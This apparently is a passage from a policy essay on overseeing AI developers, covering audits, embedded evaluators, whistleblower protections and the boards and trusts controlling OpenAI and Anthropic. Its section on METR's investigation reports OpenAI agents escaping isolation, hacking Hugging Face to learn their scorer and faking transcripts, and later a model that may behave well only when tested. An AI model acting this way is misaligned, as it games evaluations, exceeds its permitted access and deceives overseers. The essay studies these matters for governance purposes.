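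| | Question | Access needed | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product test | Can this product do something dangerous? | The product, if possible without its safeguards | The maker, a government or a charity |
| Audit | Do the organisation's claims meet a standard? | Records, staff and premises | The audited organisation |
| Investigation | What went wrong, and why? | Preserved evidence, witnesses and freedom to follow leads | A government or a charity |
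| Insider's report | What is the organisation hiding or overlooking? | None beyond the insider's job | Nobody, though it may cost the insider their career |

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a US Commerce Department centre examine their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Outside tests can be short. No outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before OpenAI released it in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

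External tests also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Finding such problems requires an audit or an investigation, and the organisation being examined usually has some control over both.

### When the audited party pays

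Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they audit lose income by giving them bad news, because a company can switch to a more lenient auditor. Strict auditors lose clients this way even if nobody offers a bribe. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Congress later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but those companies still pay for their own audits.

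The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories must have an outside firm audit their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the old system. For the other group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check their accuracy, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

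Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives caused the difference, not the choice of firms.

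The factories with reformed audits then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much factories differ). The worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. They had the most to fear from accurate readings, because the state regulator could close them down.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The first two would be easy to copy in AI, but repeat measurements would be harder. A technician can go back to the same chimney with the same instrument, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe.

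### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

Companies in the same industry can also check one another if a failure at one would hurt them all. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches the operators work and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it discusses them with the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

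Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any one plant could turn the public and regulators against every nuclear operator. Federal law also makes every operator contribute up to about $166 million per reactor if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Most utilities served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked.

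Peer pressure had limits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a harsh report on its management, and the company's top two executives left. INPO's private criticism carried more weight once the regulator had closed the plant.

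AI developers are also exposed to each other's accidents, and Anthropic told investors that an accident at another company could hurt its business. But they compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who watched a training run could copy the methods that keep the company ahead. Developers are therefore more likely to accept inspectors from outside the industry than from rivals.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

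OpenAI let outside researchers investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and spoke to nine of the company's researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

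About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The hacking test helped cause this. By its designers' estimate, 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the way the test required, so many agents looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also experimented with faking their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them, though OpenAI had not built that check. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked output.

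The visits gave the investigators better evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, and they substantially revised their report.

OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' behaviour in training since May and most of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response was also out of scope. The investigators could request data but not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

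The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read two million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words. They therefore left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied.

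OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could state whether important evidence was missing. METR worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator who takes no fee avoids the usual financial conflict of interest but still needs the company's goodwill to be invited again.

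A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The board can enter premises, copy records, compel witnesses to testify and publish without the airline's permission.

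A fuller investigation would also look for the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded in a company would already be there when something went wrong. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

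Anthropic has moved further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had been working there since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks.

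Such access lets evaluators test a company's claims, but readers still have to take some of the findings on trust. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and they could say so publicly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it means outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

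Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic also set up a business group at Accenture in 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Like Arthur Andersen, Accenture has consulting income to protect as well as its evaluation fee.

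OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

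Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks their task needs, whereas an employee might notice something nobody had asked about. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

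OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company is ignoring its own rules.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has close social ties to AI companies, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself disclosed that it shared a research centre with staff from AI companies, so the ties are real, but it does not depend on Anthropic's money. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

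The other two objections are harder to answer. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August. Even with AI tools, a handful of evaluators can examine only a small part of that work. As for authority, the older post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not meant to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight. An evaluator without authority can still be useful to someone who has it, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given any outsider the power to stop a training run.

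### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to fill this gap. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but they object that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. The bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, with a power to act as the last step.

First, every consequential decision at the company would have a named person in charge. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. If the company overrode a warning and harm followed, the record would show who had overridden it and why.

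They would also replace the evaluator with a supervisor who has stop authority, the recognised power to halt a project, test or release. All participating companies would pay into a fund that an independent body manages. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of this process, the supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

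For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that companies publish who can stop their projects, whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, how long each model took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. They call this a start, not a solution, and recommend it because a company can do it alone without slowing down or revealing technical secrets.

Publishing the names of the people who decide whether to go ahead would take little effort at present, because Pistillo and colleagues find that senior people at AI companies still make the most consequential of these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, so some companies would first have to decide who holds this power. A large developer that named the decision-maker in its framework could also be fined in California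 for breaking that framework.

Publishing a list of decision owners would probably have changed little by itself in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's leaders would not have learned about the agents' message board from it. They might have learned about it under a rule that every warning must reach a named person who has to answer it in writing, even if the company had kept the record private.

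The historical examples don't support starting with publication alone either. The New York clearing house, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings, but it could also suspend or expel a bank. INPO's members improved their plants under pressure from peers, insurers and a regulator, although the public never saw the grades. In Gujarat, auditors' reports became honest only after somebody other than the companies they audited chose, paid and checked them. Under the proposal, a company would measure its own checking time until a supervisor took over.

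Publication is therefore worth asking for, but it is enough as a first step only if someone has already committed to act on a bad answer. A large customer could, for example, refuse to buy from a developer that has never tested its power to stop. The next step is a contract with a supervisor, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company could withdraw from it just when a stop would cost the most.

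### Who protects an insider

Insiders can see evidence without waiting for an organisation to give them access. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

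Whistleblower laws try to reduce this cost by forbidding employers to retaliate. Each law covers only certain people and certain disclosures.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act |
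| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of any law or regulation | Public authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act |
| The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The organisation or authorities; the public in some cases, such as imminent danger |

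SB 53 fills an important gap, because an AI project can be dangerous without breaking any law. It also requires large developers to let the employees it covers report problems anonymously within the company, and to update them every month on the company's response. But the law doesn't protect everyone who might notice a problem. If a network engineer at OpenAI had seen the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, SB 53 would probably not have applied, because safety wasn't the engineer's job. General whistleblower law would have protected the engineer only if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law.

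Even a safety researcher would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, and California officials later decided that the completed attack was not a critical safety incident. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now covers Anthropic's staff because the company is listed, but OpenAI is still private.

None of the American laws in the table protects someone who goes straight to the press. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A general opinion like this doesn't need to reveal any secrets, but he would have risked a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality if he had supported it with internal test results.

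Employers can also discourage disclosures through contracts. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it is true and uses only public information. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreement.

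Two months later, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's other agreements. The whistleblowers alleged that these agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding such reports, and SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. Unenforceable terms can still keep people quiet, because few employees know which terms are invalid and even winning a legal fight is expensive.

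Employees may be more likely to report wrongdoing if they are offered a reward as well as protection. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward. A safety researcher whose shares are worth millions would risk a great deal by speaking out, and their main protection would be a legal claim against their employer.

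SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out contractors. An embedded evaluator who works for METR or Apollo is not the developer's employee, so the law probably wouldn't protect them if they took a redacted finding to the attorney general. They would have to rely on the terms negotiated with the developer and any protection other laws provide.

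## Boards and trusts with a public purpose

An evaluator who finds a danger has to persuade someone with the power to act on it, and in a company that power belongs to the board of directors. Directors can read internal papers, question employees, dismiss the chief executive and call off a release. An outsider would need a law, a contract or a court order to do any of these. If a researcher warns the directors that a new model conceals what it can do, they can read the test results the same day and cancel a launch planned for later that week.

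Most directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they supervise. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the directors found out about the launch on Twitter. They were entitled to see the plans but didn't know to ask.

### Whom directors have to serve

Directors owe their organisation fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to put the organisation and its purpose ahead of their own interests. What they must be loyal to depends on the kind of organisation.

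| | Charity | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must serve | The charitable purpose | The company, for the benefit of its stockholders | A balance between stockholders, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit |
| Who can enforce this | The attorney general and, in many states, fellow directors | Stockholders, suing on the company's behalf | Stockholders, but over the balancing only those with large enough holdings |
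| Who usually cannot | Donors and the people the charity serves | Customers, staff and neighbours | Customers, staff and neighbours |

Suppose a product would earn $1 billion and would lawfully expose outsiders to a small risk of disaster. A charity's directors must refuse to sell it if it would defeat the charity's purpose. An ordinary company's directors may refuse if they think a disaster would eventually cost stockholders more than the product earns. The directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse because of the danger to outsiders, or may decide that the benefits outweigh it. Delaware law protects either decision if the directors have informed themselves, have no personal stake and choose something a person of sound judgement could approve, so this legal form rarely forces a reckless board to be careful.

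OpenAI used to have a stricter rule. Under the operating agreement that investors and employees accepted from 2019, the company's duty to its mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, 2025). Since the restructuring, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). On everything else, including lobbying, they balance interests like the directors of any other public benefit corporation. How far the mission takes priority now depends on which decisions count as safety issues. Whether to release a model with a known flaw is clearly a safety issue, but how many researchers to move from safety work to a new product is harder to classify.

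### The duty to monitor

Directors can also fail in their duty by not monitoring the company. In the 1990s the health care company Caremark paid about $250 million in fines and compensation because its staff had paid doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for finding out whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they knowingly fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

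Courts allowed few stockholder suits over directors' failure to oversee risk to proceed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company in that case, Blue Bell, made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but no committee or procedure brought those reports to the directors, and the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The directors pointed out that the company had to follow government food rules and that managers kept the board informed about general operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical", and it let the suit proceed.

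Boeing's stockholders brought a similar claim against its directors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way to hear employees' safety complaints. The stockholders alleged that it treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in 2021, both because the board had no system for monitoring safety and because it had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because stockholders sue on the company's behalf in such cases. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

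These cases are exceptions. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. Stockholders have to show bad faith, so directors who set up a poor system and sincerely relied on it will usually escape liability. Stockholders must also describe the failure in detail before they can question witnesses, relying mostly on minutes and other records the company hands over. Because the claim belongs to the company, stockholders first have to show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to bring it.

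Another obstacle, especially for AI, is that directors may escape liability for poor oversight if their company broke no law. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update that the software company SolarWinds sent to as many as 18,000 customers. Stockholders complained that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its committees for about two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, partly because the board had assigned oversight of cybersecurity to committees and partly because the stockholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law. Directors of an AI company could also argue that no law was broken, since a model can be dangerous without being illegal.

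SB 53 weakens this defence in California, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law. A board with no means of hearing about such breaches would resemble Blue Bell's. But if OpenAI's directors had a working safety committee in 2026 and the early warnings about the company's agents never reached it, the directors would probably win.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

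In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and full legal control of the company. On 17 November, four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the sixth director, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Investors had no vote on either decision. Four days later Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

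The directors still doubted Altman's candour, but they needed the cooperation of OpenAI's employees, its investors and Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale was in doubt without him. Investors also pressed for his return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public. It had no seat on the board, but it had rights to OpenAI's technology and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him.

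A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when the staff, money and technology can all leave with that person. If OpenAI's directors had held out, they might have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while the same people built similar models at Microsoft, outside any charity's control. That would have done little to serve OpenAI's mission.

The directors also weakened their own position by giving staff and investors no examples of what Altman had concealed, so few people outside the boardroom had a reason to take their side. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified at a trial in 2026 that he had misled them. They might have won more support by explaining this at the time, although they may have had legal reasons for staying silent.

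Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an outside review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the dismissal. A law firm conducted the review for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary. If that finding is right, the episode does not show whether the directors could have stopped a dangerous product. Employees give up much less when a release is delayed than when they lose their leader, since they keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares. But directors who remember how quickly their predecessors lost may hesitate to delay a release.

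### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

A company can completely separate votes from claims on profits. Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock but has no vote on general matters, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Ebrahim treats votes and claims on profits as the same thing when arguing that the Foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. The Foundation's stake of about 26% determines how much it gains if OpenAI Group prospers, but doesn't determine whom it may appoint.

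The stake does affect control in one way, by making it harder for other shareholders to remove directors. Not For Private Gain points out that only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but it isn't the only body that can dismiss them. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also do so, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. Shareholders could use removals to harass a cautious board, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

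A stake in profits can also influence the people who hold the votes. The Foundation has a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. Any large shareholding does this, but the deadline makes it worse because the Foundation gets no extra shares under this right if the tenfold rise comes after year 15.

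Ebrahim is right that the nonprofit Foundation's control shrank in 2025, though the loss can't be expressed as a percentage. Before the restructuring, the Foundation controlled the management of the whole business. Now it can appoint and remove directors, and safety and security decisions need its approval, but the Group's own board decides the rest.

The Foundation's most important instrument is its Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, the committee can require changes to safety measures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation is also entitled to see the company's research and models and to speak to its employees. The agreement preserves the committee's earlier powers, but these are set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The committee's members also need enough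 time and staff to understand what they are approving. Campaigners doubted that a handful of part-time directors could realistically do this, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year review by critics of the restructuring.

The committee's chair must not sit on the Group's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, holds the post and for almost a year was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He helped develop methods for training models from human feedback while at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano attends meetings of the Group's board as an observer without a vote.

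The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since the agreement required a second separate director by late October. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, including two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026. If the Foundation considered dismissing the Group's board for recklessness, these nine would be voting on their own dismissal. They have to attend yearly training on their duties to the two organisations, which may help them recognise a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

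Overlap has some merit, because a director who attends the company's meetings hears about problems early, whereas a separate board might know only what managers chose to pass on. Christiano's position as an observer addresses this problem better than a shared board does, because he can listen without having to serve the Group's stockholders. The Foundation could fill more of its seats this way.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

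Anthropic has no charity above it. It is a public benefit corporation whose prospectus divides power among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote a share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
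| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no shares in Anthropic. When the company created the trust in 2023, the trust could elect only a few directors, and its share of the board grew over time, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes. It can now elect four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. The founders' share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders win even if every other shareholder votes against them. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president,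 as two of the three directors elected this way.

Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to cast their votes. If they can't agree, their votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors therefore have influence mainly when the founders disagree. The arrangement ends once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

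The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds because it depends on the trust filling all four of its seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the trust had filled only three of them in early October 2026, while the other three directors were in place. A vote could therefore split evenly, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Amodei, would break the tie. This meant he could win a vote against every director the trust had chosen.

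Trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they can't order the company to hold back a model. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block some major decisions. But four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, the terms governing the trust were still undisclosed.

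The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. This protects them from investors, but it also means nobody outside the trust routinely judges their work. Before making an appointment, they must notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, which gives management a chance to object but not a veto. Most listed companies need independent directors on such a committee, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reprints the Reuters report on this).

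Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its four current members fit that description. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. They are well qualified to recognise a badly run institution, but they would have to get the knowledge needed to judge whether a model has hidden its abilities in a test from somebody else. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

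### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders can't use their 50.1% to dismiss the trust's directors, because the trust uses its own share to decide who holds those seats. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which count only on a few specified matters.

Earlier versions of the trust had a similar override, but stockholders held it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. If investors could reach that majority, they could undo a trust meant to restrain them. The new arrangement moves the decision from outside investors to people who work at the company.

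A good reason to have some override is that trustees who appoint one another may make serious mistakes, which nobody could correct without one. According to Fortune, legal scholars call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. The scholars warn that trustees or directors with such power may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended.

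The choice of who holds the override is more worrying, because the founders and employees are the two groups whose alliance would have defeated the trust anyway. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees backed the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's trustees removed a popular leader or delayed a valuable product, its employees might also side against them, with a formal vote as well as the threat to resign. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety might instead refuse to support the founders. But many of them also own shares, so the trust can rely less on their conscience when more money is at stake.

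Anthropic told investors that it had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had chosen not to build image and video generators. This restraint counts in favour of the people who run the company, but it is poor evidence of whether the trust works, since the trust would be needed only if those people wanted to go ahead.

### A profitable release and a credible warning

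Suppose a developer is ten days from releasing a model that it expects to earn $3.65 billion in its first year. A safety researcher reports that the model seems to behave well only when it recognises a test. Checking this would delay the release by three weeks. A rival plans to launch a similar model next week.

Each day of delay costs $10 million in revenue, so the check costs $210 million, plus the value of any customers who choose the rival and never come back. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the researcher is right, and that the release would then do $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so waiting is worthwhile for society unless the lost customers are worth more than $790 million. The company might still prefer to release, because it would not pay for all the damage. Managers will also tell the board that the rival's model may have the same flaw, so the public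 will be exposed whatever the company does. This is partly right, but a second flawed model still adds to the danger, and the rival's managers are probably making the same argument to their board.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and makes a recommendation, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough, according to Stokel-Walker. If he approves the release, the Safety and Security Committee can still halt it. Its members may not take the $3.65 billion into account, because the agreement with the attorneys general requires them to consider only the mission.

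Investors couldn't remove Kolter for halting the release, because their votes affect only the Group's directors. The Foundation's board could replace him as chair, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the Group's board. But the new chair would have to be a director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Unless the board recruited somebody, Christiano would be the only eligible replacement, and he has spent much of his career on this kind of danger. On paper, the committee's refusal would therefore be fairly hard to overturn within ten days. Staff could again threaten to leave, but a three-week delay would give them much less reason to than the loss of Altman did.

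At Anthropic, it is less clear who decides. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. Management would probably decide first, and the board could overrule it. Directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three only if there were at least four of them. Unlike OpenAI's committee, they would also have to weigh stockholders' interests, though the law would protect them if they chose to wait.

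If the trust's directors approved the release, the trustees could replace them, but would have to find willing successors within ten days. If those directors blocked the release, the founders would need the employees' help to dismiss them. The board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the founders' votes could keep him on the board.

Neither company has to announce that somebody gave a warning or that its board considered a halt. OpenAI's committee can't act on a report that the internal safety group doesn't pass on. Anthropic's trustees are further from the process, because they can't judge how their directors handled a report until it has reached the board. The METR staff inside Anthropic might learn of the warning if the researcher told them or the test results were among the records they read. OpenAI's senior executives must meet the attorneys general at least once a quarter,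 but the model might be on sale for weeks before the subject came up.

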